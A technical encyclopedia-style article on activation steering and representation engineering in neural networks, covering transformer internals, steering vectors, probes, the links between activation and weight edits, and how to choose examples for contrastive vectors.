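# Intervening on a neural network's activations at a chosen layer: methods, effects and side effects

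## Layers, activations and the idea of changing them

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. Researchers can read and change these numbers while the network runs. A change alters what the later layers receive, so it can alter the output even though the network's trained weights stay the same. The most common names for this practice are activation steering, activation engineering and representation engineering. Researchers use it to control language models, for instance to make their text more positive or their answers more truthful, and to find out which internal quantities a network relies on.

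### Inside a forward pass

Training sets a network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms what it receives. The weights are the same for every input. A *forward pass* is one run of the network on one input, from the first layer to the last. During the pass, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its *activation*, that depends on the input.

A list of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point, so researchers treat an activation as a vector with a length and a direction. Layers in image classifiers often produce a grid of numbers with a width, a height and a number of channels. Researchers can treat this grid as a vector too, by laying its numbers out in a single row.

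Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a separate vector for every token position. The first vector at each position is the token's *embedding*, which the model looks up in a table that it learned in training. Every layer then changes this vector in two steps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of language models, write the two steps as sums. With x for the vectors that enter layer l, and m for the result halfway through the layer:

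mₗ = xₗ + Attention(xₗ)

xₗ₊₁ = mₗ + MLP(mₗ)

The *attention* block moves information between positions. It has several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the current position with the earlier ones, turns the comparison into a set of proportions, and uses them to mix in information from the earlier positions. The *MLP* block (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the block's neurons.

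Each block adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and this running sum is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research, has 12 layers and a vector of 768 numbers at each position. A ten-token prompt gives ten such vectors at every layer.

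Because the stream is a sum, a vector that an experimenter adds enters it in the same way as a block's output, and later layers read the total. Attention at each position in the text uses only that position and earlier ones, so a change at one position can affect that position and later ones but not earlier ones. The two equations omit a step in which real transformers rescale the vector before a block reads it. Because of this rescaling, the effect of an added vector depends on its size relative to the activation it is added to.

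### What an intervention is

An *intervention* is any change to an activation during a forward pass while the weights stay fixed. Adding a vector is the most common kind. An experimenter can also delete or amplify part of an activation, or replace it with an activation from another run. The *site* of an intervention is the layer, component (such as the residual stream or one attention head) and token position where it occurs.

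*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which the aim is to make GPT-2 continue a hostile sentence in a warm tone. The experimenter runs the model on "Love" and records the activations that enter a chosen layer, does the same for "Hate", and subtracts the second set from the first. The difference, multiplied by a coefficient, is the *steering vector*. The experimenter then runs the model on "I hate you because" and adds the steering vector at the chosen layer. The unmodified model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". An early demonstration on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, inserted the vector just before layer 6 with a coefficient of 5.

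Turner and colleagues measured how often this works for a different vector, built to make the model talk about weddings. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. Other targets were harder, and an hour of searching by hand did not produce a vector that made GPT-2 switch to French. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes the same unevenness in more recent work, where an intervention can succeed on one prompt and fail on another, and the right strength varies with both the concept and the prompt.

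### How it differs from prompting and fine-tuning

Steering is one of several ways to change what a trained model writes. Turner and colleagues sort these methods by the point at which they act.

| Point of action | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | Prompt engineering | The words the model reads |
| Token embeddings | Soft prompting | Learned vectors that stand in for words |
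| Activations | Adding a steering vector | The computation from the chosen layer onwards |
| Weights | Fine-tuning, weight editing | The model itself, for every later input |
| Decoding | Guided decoding | The choice of the next token |

A prompt also changes activations, but indirectly. The person who writes it chooses only the words, which determine the vectors at every layer, and *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) points out that the result often depends on the exact wording. An intervention sets the activation itself and leaves the earlier layers of that pass unchanged. It can also produce activations that no text would produce. Turner and colleagues conjecture that this could be an advantage. If a model has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians, there may be no prompt that makes it write eloquent mathematics, because nothing in its training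 text was both, but an intervention might activate the two abilities together. The risk is that the later layers were never trained on activations of that kind.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, changes the weights and so affects how the model processes every later input, whereas a steering vector acts only while someone adds it to the activations. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, takes little compute to apply, and can be combined with prompting. It requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial chatbot normally lack.

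Changing activations and changing weights overlap more than the table suggests. An MLP block can include a *bias*, a fixed vector that it adds to its output for every input. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) notes that adding a steering vector to the block's activations is equivalent to adding it to this bias. Adding the same vector at every position for every input therefore amounts to a very small edit of the weights. In practice, activation steering differs because the experimenter can vary the change from one request or token to the next.

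### The assumption behind adding a vector

Why should subtracting "Hate" from "Love" give anything useful? Most of the field starts from the *linear representation hypothesis*, which makes three assumptions about how a network encodes concepts:

- A concept corresponds to a direction in activation space.
- The intensity of the concept corresponds to how far the activation extends in that direction.
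- Concepts combine by addition, so that an activation is roughly the sum of the concepts present in it.

If v is a vector of length 1 in the direction of positive sentiment, the dot product x · v measures how much positive sentiment the activation x contains. Adding α times v gives

(x + αv) · v = x · v + α

because v · v equals 1. The intervention raises the measured sentiment by exactly α and leaves everything at right angles to v as it was. On the same assumptions, subtraction isolates a concept. The activations for "Love" and "Hate" share whatever comes from being a single short English word at the start of a text. The shared part cancels, and what remains is mostly the difference in feeling. Adding the "Love" activations alone, without the subtraction, gave rather unloving text.

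The classic illustration comes from word vectors, an older technique that gives every word one fixed vector. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are linear, from a strong version, that all of them are, and find much better support for the weak one. Steering towards a concept needs only the weak version, provided that concept is linear.

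A second hypothesis, *superposition*, holds that networks represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, so the directions of some concepts must overlap slightly. If two concept directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.1, adding 10 units along the first also adds 1 unit along the second. Under this hypothesis, adding even a perfectly chosen vector disturbs other concepts a little, and adding a larger one disturbs them more.

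### A short history, 2017 to 2023

The main ideas come from a few years of work on models that are small by 2026 standards. Some of the earliest examples are from image generation, where by 2016 researchers could make a generated face smile by moving the generator's internal variables along one direction.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, applied concept directions to image classifiers to measure how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a prediction such as "zebra". They collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, recorded one layer's activations for both, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector at right angles to the linear classifier's boundary is the *concept activation vector*. For each zebra picture, they calculated whether moving the activation a tiny step along this vector would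 raise the network's "zebra" score, and they reported the share of pictures for which it would. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times, and rejected concepts whose scores were not consistent. Stripes passed this test for the class "zebra", as did the colour red for "fire engine". The concept "female" was relevant to the class "apron", a bias that nobody had trained the network to have. The method uses a derivative to estimate the effect of a very small push, without running the network on a changed activation.

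In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) changed a language model's activations. They paired a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 with a tiny second model that scored text for an attribute such as positive sentiment. Before each new token, they computed which change to GPT-2's stored internal state (the keys and values that its attention heads use to look back at earlier text) would raise that score. They moved the state a few small steps in that direction and then sampled the token. Given the opening "The potato", the negative setting produced a warning that potatoes make people fat and can even kill them, and the positive setting produced a cheerful recipe for potato chips. Setting the strength of the change to zero restored the original model. These changes alone led to unrealistic text, so the method also included a term that kept the output close to what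 the unmodified model would write. The method was slow because it needed a new round of optimisation for every token.

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used optimisation to find a fixed vector for each sentence that made a frozen GPT-2 write exactly that sentence. With the vector in the middle layers, the model reproduced sentences of up to 128 tokens almost perfectly. They then averaged the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews separately and used the difference between the averages to flip the sentiment of other reviews. "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at strengths 0.5 and 1.0 and became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. In the opposite direction, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about a bitter taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" only at 2.0. The experiment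 shows that arithmetic on such vectors can change a sentence's sentiment, but each sentence needed its own search before it could be edited.

In 2023, Turner and colleagues removed the need for a search. They computed a vector with two forward passes, one for each prompt in a pair, and a subtraction, so a new vector could be tried within minutes. On a standard test of toxic language, their method lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, a language model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues replaced the single pair of prompts with an average over many pairs of examples. Each pair showed a behaviour and its opposite, such as a factual answer and an invented one.

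Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "representation engineering" in *Representation Engineering*. They contrasted their approach with *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain a network from the bottom up through its neurons and the connections between them. They studied whole activation vectors and divided the work into *reading*, which locates a concept in the activations, and *control*, which changes it. Their main example was honesty. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they reported accuracy 18.1 percentage points higher than when the model answered without examples. They also studied power-seeking, emotion, bias and memorised text, and so presented a handful of previously separate techniques as one programme.

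### How recent surveys organise the field

The division into reading and control has lasted. Bartoszcze and colleagues build their survey on it, and *REVEAL* (2026) still uses it to sort the work of 2023 and 2024. Wehner and colleagues, who reviewed more than 130 papers, add a step in between. First, a researcher identifies how the model represents a concept by comparing activations on chosen inputs, optimising a change until the outputs look right, or letting an algorithm find recurring features and labelling them afterwards. The researcher then chooses what kind of object will represent the concept, usually a vector but sometimes a matrix, and finally applies that object to new inputs. The middle step is easy to overlook, but choosing a single vector relies on the linear representation hypothesis because it assumes that the concept is a direction.

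Zhang and colleagues, who survey over 200 papers, start by listing the parts of the network a researcher can act on, from embeddings and the residual stream down to single neurons. They then ask how to locate the parts responsible for a behaviour, how to steer them, and how doing so improves the model. Their scheme gives more weight to diagnosis than the older division does. The surveys also set different boundaries for the field than a definition based on activations alone would. Wehner and colleagues include methods that edit weights but exclude activation patching, a standard tool for testing causes that replaces an activation with one from another run. "Representation engineering" therefore overlaps with "intervening on activations" but does not mean the same thing.

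*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a set of stress tests for steering methods, groups them by the source of the change: differences between contrasting examples, directions found in the model's representations, optimised vectors, and features from *sparse autoencoders*, separately trained networks that break an activation down into a few recognisable parts. The paper argues that, across all four groups, researchers have worked mainly on constructing the steering signal and have left open how to judge whether a method is reliable enough to deploy.

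## Cutting a network in two at a chosen layer

Every intervention needs a place to act, so the first step is to choose a layer. That layer divides the network into two functions: h, which runs from the input up to the cut, and g, which runs from the cut to the output. For an input x, the whole network f computes

f(x) = g(h(x))

The activation at the cut is a = h(x). An intervention adds some change δ to it, and the output becomes

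g(h(x) + δ)

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) call the pair of functions a *slice* in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*. The notation covers more than steering vectors. Setting δ = b − a replaces a with an activation b from another run, and setting δ = −(a · v)v deletes the part of a along a unit vector v.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Consider a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units first compute a₁ = x and a₂ = 1 − x. Each unit then passes its number on if the number is positive and passes on zero otherwise, a common rule called ReLU. The cut comes just before this rule, so the later part of the network is

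g(a) = 5 − max(0, a₁) + 3 · max(0, a₂)

For x = 2, the activation is (2, −1) and the output is 5 − 2 + 0 = 3. We now add t to both units, so δ = (t, t).

| Strength t | Edited activation | Actual output | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −1) | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | (2.5, −0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | (3, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | (3.5, 0.5) | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | (5, 2) | 6 | 0 |

A weak push lowers the output, but a strong push in the same direction raises it, because the second unit has no effect until its number passes zero and then outweighs the first. The edited activations, (5, 2), also never occur in normal use, because they add up to 7, while a₁ and a₂ add up to 1 for every input.

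### The first-order estimate and where it fails

The last column of the table comes from calculus. The *Jacobian* J of g is a grid of rates of change, with one row for each output number and one column for each activation number. Each entry gives the rate at which one output changes as one activation number rises. On a straight path from a to a + δ, the output changes at the rate J · δ, with J taken at the current point of the path. Adding up these changes gives the exact total:

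g(a + δ) − g(a) = ∫₀¹ J(a + sδ) · δ ds

If J hardly changes along the path, its value at the starting point is good enough for the whole of it:

g(a + δ) − g(a) ≈ J(a) · δ

This is the *first-order estimate*. It takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives the row of J for a chosen output, and that row is enough to estimate the effect of any δ on that output without another run. Kim and colleagues' method of concept activation vectors relies on this estimate, since it tests only whether a tiny step would raise the score for "zebra".

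In the toy network, J is (−1, 0) at the starting point, so the estimate for δ = (3, 3) is −3, but the true change is +3. The estimate is wrong because J becomes (−1, 3) once a₂ passes zero, a third of the way along the path. The zero in the original J also makes the second unit look irrelevant, but raising a₂ alone by 3 increases the output from 3 to 9.

The estimate implies that doubling a push doubles its effect and that the effects of two pushes add. Large language models can violate both rules. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when scaled to four different lengths, and two vectors that each steer towards their own task but towards an unrelated one when added together. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, they show that such violations are possible,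 but not how common they are with ordinary steering vectors. Still, a derivative measured at strength zero is weak evidence about what a large push will do.

### Correcting an image classifier halfway through

In a plain feed-forward image classifier, each layer takes input only from the layer before it, so g's only input is the activation at the cut. Laguna and colleagues had medical uses in mind, such as when a doctor sees a fracture that the classifier missed in an X-ray. The doctor could overrule the diagnosis, but may not know exactly how the fracture should change it. Their method lets the doctor correct the finding, and the network then computes the new diagnosis.

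The method has three steps. First, the researchers train a probe q, a small classifier that predicts concepts such as "fracture" from the activation a, using a modest set of labelled examples. Next, for a particular image and a corrected list of concepts c′, they search for a new activation a′ that minimises

λ · L(q(a′), c′) + d(a, a′)

Here L measures how far the probe's reading of a′ is from the corrected concepts, d is the distance from the original activation, and λ sets the balance between the two. Finally, they run g on a′. In an illustrative example, the classifier mistakes a grizzly bear for an otter, and correcting concepts such as "fierce" and "timid" changes the answer to "grizzly bear".

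With a linear probe for a single concept, q(a) = w · a, the smallest edit that makes the reading exactly c′ has a simple form:

δ = ((c′ − w · a) / ‖w‖²) w

The edit moves the activation along the probe's weight vector, and moves it further when the probe's original output was further from the target. A search with a non-linear probe can follow a curved path.

Laguna and colleagues define *intervenability* as the average drop in prediction error from such corrections. Corrections improved the predictions of ordinary trained classifiers, and worked considerably better after the researchers trained the networks further to use them. On chest X-rays, networks with this extra training responded better to corrections than concept bottleneck models, which have a built-in layer of named concepts. The simplest version of the training changes only g and leaves h and its activations as they were, so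 how well an edit works depends partly on how the later layers were trained.

An edit can also fail because the network stores the same fact twice. In *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) describe a network that records "animal or vehicle" identically in two neurons. A probe may learn to read one neuron while the later layers use the other, so an edit changes the probe's output but not the network's. They hid random parts of the activation while training the probe, which forces it to use every copy. They tested this on a small classifier that sorted images into ten classes with about 51% accuracy. Writing the correct answer to "animal or vehicle?" into its third layer raised accuracy to only 53%, or 54% with probes trained this way.

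### The sites in a transformer

A transformer offers many more places to cut. According to *Implementing activation steering*, a guide for newcomers, steering is possible at almost any layer or module, and the residual stream is a common choice. For example, Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, has 24 layers, each with 1,024 numbers in the residual stream and 3,584 MLP neurons at every token position.

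| Site | What a change there does |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | Alters the running sum that all later layers read at that position |
| Attention head | Passes through the block's output matrix and then joins the stream |
| MLP output | Joins the stream directly, next to everything already in it |
| Single neuron | Adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream |

The last row follows from how an MLP block works. Each neuron has its own column in the block's second matrix, and the block multiplies that column by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" that the model already contains.

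Adding a fixed vector to the MLP output has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream just afterwards, because the sum is the same. The two sites differ when the change depends on the activation. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that the MLP output in a Llama model accounts for only 40–70% of the size of the layer's total output. A change computed from the MLP output alone leaves out what the attention block and earlier layers add to the stream. They recommend intervening after the whole layer, where the sum is complete. Experimenters usually choose which of the 24 layers to use by testing.

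An experimenter can also edit one token position, a range of positions or all of them, and this choice determines how much of the original information reaches later layers.

### Why an edit leaks, and the Othello experiment

In a transformer, the activation at a layer is a row of vectors, one for each token. The formula f(x) = g(h(x)) holds exactly only if h(x) means the entire row, but experimenters often edit only one vector. At the next layer, attention mixes the original information from earlier, unedited positions back into the edited one. Later tokens also attend to the unedited positions.

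In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. The model had eight layers and used 512 numbers to represent each move at each layer. Its training data contained only lists of moves, such as "C4" and "E6", without the board or the rules. Even so, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The model could have achieved this by keeping track of the board, or by learning only which moves tend to follow which.

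They trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer did much better, with an error rate of 1.7% at the seventh layer. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To test that, the researchers changed the activation until the probe reported a different board, with a single disc flipped, and checked whether the predicted moves became legal on the new board. They made the change in small steps down the slope of the probe's error:

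a′ = a − α · ∂L(q(a), B′)/∂a

where B′ is the board with the flipped disc and α is the step size.

The researchers reasoned that editing one layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers would bring in information about the old board from earlier moves. So they edited the last token's activation at a starting layer, let the model compute the next layer, edited again, and continued to the final layer. In one game, probe readings showed that the layer after the first edit had turned the disc back to its original colour, but the new colour held after further edits at later layers.

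The team ran 1,000 cases on boards reachable through legal play and 1,000 on unreachable boards. In each case they compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board and counted the moves wrongly included or omitted. Editing five layers, starting from layer 4, worked best, with an average of 0.12 errors on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones. Without an edit, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59. The success on unreachable boards matters more because those positions could not have appeared in training.

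Repeating the edit at successive layers can limit a leak. So can editing every position, which leaves no unedited vectors in the row, or editing an early position, so that all later tokens attend to the changed version.

### When editing activations equals editing weights

Some activation edits have an exact counterpart in the weights. Adding a constant vector is equivalent to changing the layer's bias from b to b + m v, in the notation of *Why Steering Works* (2026), where v is the direction and m the strength. This requires the layer to have a bias, which the linear layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B lack. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) observes that weights cannot absorb a constant offset. This is true of a weight matrix W without a bias, because W z is zero whenever the input z is zero.

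The matrix can absorb a push whose strength depends on the input. A *rank-one* change adds to W a matrix u vᵀ in which every column is a multiple of the same vector u. The layer's output becomes

(W + u vᵀ) z = W z + (v · z) u

The edit adds (v · z)u to the original output. The dot product v · z is large for inputs that resemble v, zero for inputs at right angles to it, and negative for inputs that point the other way. Deleting a direction d from the layer's output is a special case, with u = d and v = −Wᵀd, which gives the edited matrix W − d dᵀW. *WAQS* (2026) extends the idea to steering that adds a matrix times the activation plus a constant, and shows that this change can also be folded exactly into the weights.

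Fine-tuning changes many matrices at once, so activation edits can match it only approximately. Adila and colleagues compared small weight changes with small activation changes inside an MLP block. To first order, changing the block's input matrices acts like shifting the activation that enters the block. Only an edit after the block can imitate changes to its output matrix. If the block receives x from the residual stream and adds F(x) to it, fine-tuning the block can change F(x) but not x, while an edit after the block acts on the sum x + F(x). In their experiments, activation edits with trained, input-dependent strength came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. Training both kinds of change together beat either alone by up to 3.8%.

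Two other papers use the overlap. *First-Order Steering* (2026) turns a fine-tuned adapter, a small add-on to the weights, into a steering vector by averaging the adapter's first-order effect over a sample of activations. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained one added vector per layer in four models and changed nothing else. With these vectors, the models matched or sometimes exceeded the accuracy of fully fine-tuned models on two sets of maths problems. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly brings out skills the model already has on such problems.

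### GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen

The equivalence became the centre of a public argument in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B's maths by editing its weights, without gradients or a training loop. When Qwen reasons at length, it tends to repeat the same few lines until it reaches its token limit. Of its answers to the 500 maths problems in MATH-500, 93% reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra changed about 0.015% of the weights, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers presented this as an early sign that language models will optimise networks by reasoning directly about their weights.

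Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs what Astra did. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It recorded the residual stream for both and took the difference of the averages as a "loop direction" u. Then it went to the output matrices of the MLP blocks in layers 15 and 19 and subtracted from each column wⱼ a multiple of the part that lay along u:

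wⱼ → wⱼ − α (u · wⱼ) u

With α = 1, the column writes nothing along u. With α = 6, a column that originally wrote c along u writes −5c, so it pushes the model away from looping whenever its neuron is active. Astra found the direction in 15 minutes and spent about eight hours choosing columns and strengths, testing each option on a fresh batch of training problems.

| Columns changed in each of the two layers | α | Accuracy |
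|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | about 9% |
| All | 1 | 33% |
| All | 2 | 43% |
| All | 3 | 48% |
| 64 | 6 | 55% |

A random direction in place of u reached only 12.5%, so the gain depended on the direction. Each edited matrix changes by u vᵀ, so the edit adds (v · z)u to the residual stream at every token, as in the rank-one case above. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) concluded on 17 November that Astra had rediscovered activation steering, with a fixed direction computed from contrasting examples and a strength that is linear in the current activation. They improved the edit by training the vector that sets the strength. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own transcripts, and they credit Astra with that choice. The algebra supports their reading of the edit, but it has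 no bearing on the other experiments by Takehi and colleagues, in which Astra wrote small game-playing networks from scratch.

To test whether the search needed a frontier model, Barry replaced the eight-hour search with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem, that finds the smallest v that pushes looping tokens away from u and leaves productive tokens almost untouched. Solving it takes a couple of runs of about a minute each. Using Astra's direction, the program's edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500 with 16,291 changed weights, against 50.9% for Astra's own edit with 130,188. With a direction computed automatically from Qwen's own transcripts, it scored 47.8%.

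In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned only the weights with the largest gradients, using Qwen's own correct answers as training data. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, changing 140 weights raised accuracy from 15.4% to 39.0%. Of these, 113 belong to four channels in the first three layers whose values hardly vary from token to token. If a channel is always close to its mean μ, changing its column in the weight matrix by Δ adds nearly the same vector, μΔ, at every position, so the training had in effect built a bias in a model that has none. To check this, Syed took an edit confined to four such channels, computed the three constant vectors it implied, and added them to the unmodified model. On 96 problems, the model with added vectors scored 45.8%, the model with edited weights 42.7% and the original 11.5%. Weights outside these channels also matter. In an edit of 1,398 weights, changing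 only the 510 outside the channels gave about 33% accuracy, and changing only the 888 inside gave about 25%. Syed did not test whether the changes outside the channels also amount to adding constant vectors.

Looping can therefore be reduced by a gradient edit, which acts at least partly as a constant push in the early layers, or by Astra's push in the middle layers, which depends on the input. Astra's push is larger when the model loops, since the signal it reverses is 40–56% larger in looping text than in finished text. It lets the model reason for a long time, and with the full 32,768 tokens it scored 52.1% in Syed's re-run, against 45.7% for a gradient edit of 1,398 weights. With 4,096 tokens the gradient edit did better, scoring 39.5% against 6.7%. Qwen already scores 41.0% with its long reasoning switched off, so much of the gain from either method restores an ability that the looping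 had hidden.

The gradient edit is also an example of effects that do not add. In Syed's test of the two parts of the 1,398-weight edit, the model finished about 65 of 500 answers with each part alone. If the effects added, it would finish about 130 with the whole edit, but it finished about 340. When Astra's edit was combined with a larger gradient edit, the pair scored 49.7% with the gradient edit at full strength, less than Astra's edit alone, and 62.2% with it at half strength. The 62.2% is probably slightly too high, because it is the best of three strengths tried on the test problems themselves, though quarter strength also did well, at 59.8%.

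## Recording activations and choosing the examples to compare

Most of the vectors described so far came from subtracting one set of recorded activations from another. Any difference between the two sets enters the vector, whether or not the experimenter intended it. The vector therefore depends on which examples the experimenter compares and at which token they record the activations.

### Recording with a hook

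A *hook* is a function that an experimenter attaches to one part of a network. Each time that part produces an output, the software passes the output to the hook, which can copy it to record the activations or return a changed version to intervene on them.

Joschka Braun's 2025 master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, follows a typical procedure. It uses Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at each token position. One question offers a choice between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars now. To study impatience, the experimenter writes the question twice, ending one copy with "Answer: (B" and the other with "Answer: (A". The steps are then:

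1. Attach a hook to the output of layer 13.
2. Run the model once on each copy.
3. Keep the vector at the answer letter and discard the others.
4. Repeat for 250 questions about the same behaviour and store all 500 vectors.
5. Average the 250 differences to get the steering vector.
6. Test the vector on 500 questions that played no part in building it.

Testing on the held-out questions shows whether the vector captures the behaviour or only quirks of the first 250 questions. The experimenter also needs the individual vectors to check whether they are similar across examples. Storing all of them takes about 4 megabytes at two bytes per number.

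### Which token to record

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at the last token of a prompt can depend on the whole prompt but not on the answer's tokens. The vector at an answer letter also reflects which answer was chosen. An average over all the tokens of a response reflects its content and style, and reduces the influence of individual words. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering models that write and grade short answers, computed vectors from the last prompt token, the prompt average and the response average, and used the response average in its experiments.

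Averaging activations over a response requires a finished response for every example. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), the researchers ran stored responses back through Qwen 2.5-7B and averaged the activations over their tokens. Another model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait, such as altruism. The researchers kept a pair only if the positive response scored at least 50 and the negative one scored below 50, which removes pairs in which the model did not follow its prompt. Averaging also suits properties spread over a whole text. For vectors that represent a language, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that averaging over tokens worked better than using the last token, which may be only a punctuation mark.

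In chat models, software wraps the user's text in a *template* of extra tokens that mark where each speaker begins. The number of these tokens differs between models, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that this can change the best position for recording. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) measured how much the position matters for 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded at each of the four template tokens that end every prompt, keeping the prompts and the method of computing the vector the same. The table gives the share of concepts for which steering succeeded.

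| Type of concept | Marker opening the speaker label | The word "assistant" | Marker closing the label | Line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 12.1% |
| Love of a place | 76.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 24.7% | 62.5% | 33.4% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 13.5% | 54.7% | 33.9% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 78.8% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Average | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% |

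Moving the recording position by two tokens lowers the success rate for fears from 74.5% to 10.3% and raises it for moods from 72.5% to 99.0%. When a vector fails, the model may still have a usable representation of the concept at another token. Davarmanesh and colleagues raised the average success rate to 78.2% by choosing, at each layer, the token with the highest attention to the words that introduce the concept.

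A simple programming error can also cause activations to be recorded at the wrong token. Software often adds padding tokens to shorter texts so that it can process several texts at once. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), recording at a fixed position frequently captured padding or an end-of-text marker. The researchers corrected this by locating the closing parenthesis after the answer separately for each model.

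### Keeping other differences out

The simplest way to keep other differences out of the comparison is to change one thing at a time. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour. Both versions in a pair use the same prompt and template, but one expresses the behaviour and the other suppresses it. Because they share a topic, subtracting their activations cancels most of the topic's effect. The researchers also kept a set of prompts only if steering changed the intended behaviour at least 1.5 times as much as any other behaviour they measured.

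Some unwanted difference usually remains. The two versions of the 10-dollar question differ in the choice they express, but also in the answer letter. Let b be the effect of the impatient choice on the recorded difference, and c the effect of writing B instead of A. A pair with B as the impatient answer gives b + c, and a pair with A as the impatient answer gives b − c. If B is the impatient answer in a share p of the pairs, the average difference is

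b + (2p − 1)c

At p = 0.5, the letter's effect cancels out. At p = 0.9, 80% of it remains, so the vector pushes the model towards the letter B as well as towards impatience.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, built a vector that captured a preference for a label instead of better reasoning. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, and the model answered "entailment" every time. It was right that "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", and wrong that "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob". They built the vector from successful cases minus failed ones, but success depended almost entirely on the label. Applying the vector only to contradictions raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while applying it to rules the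 model already handled correctly cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. They suggest balancing the labels within the successes and failures, or swapping the labels in the templates.

Topic can dominate a vector in the same way. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built two equal-sized sets of examples for ten concepts. One had a natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from one group of topics. They computed each vector as the average for one concept minus the average over all concepts. They scored steering from 0 to 2, combining the presence of the concept with fluency and relevance. The score was 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed examples, whose vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.849 with the topic direction. Removing that direction raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that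 the topic had caused the drop.

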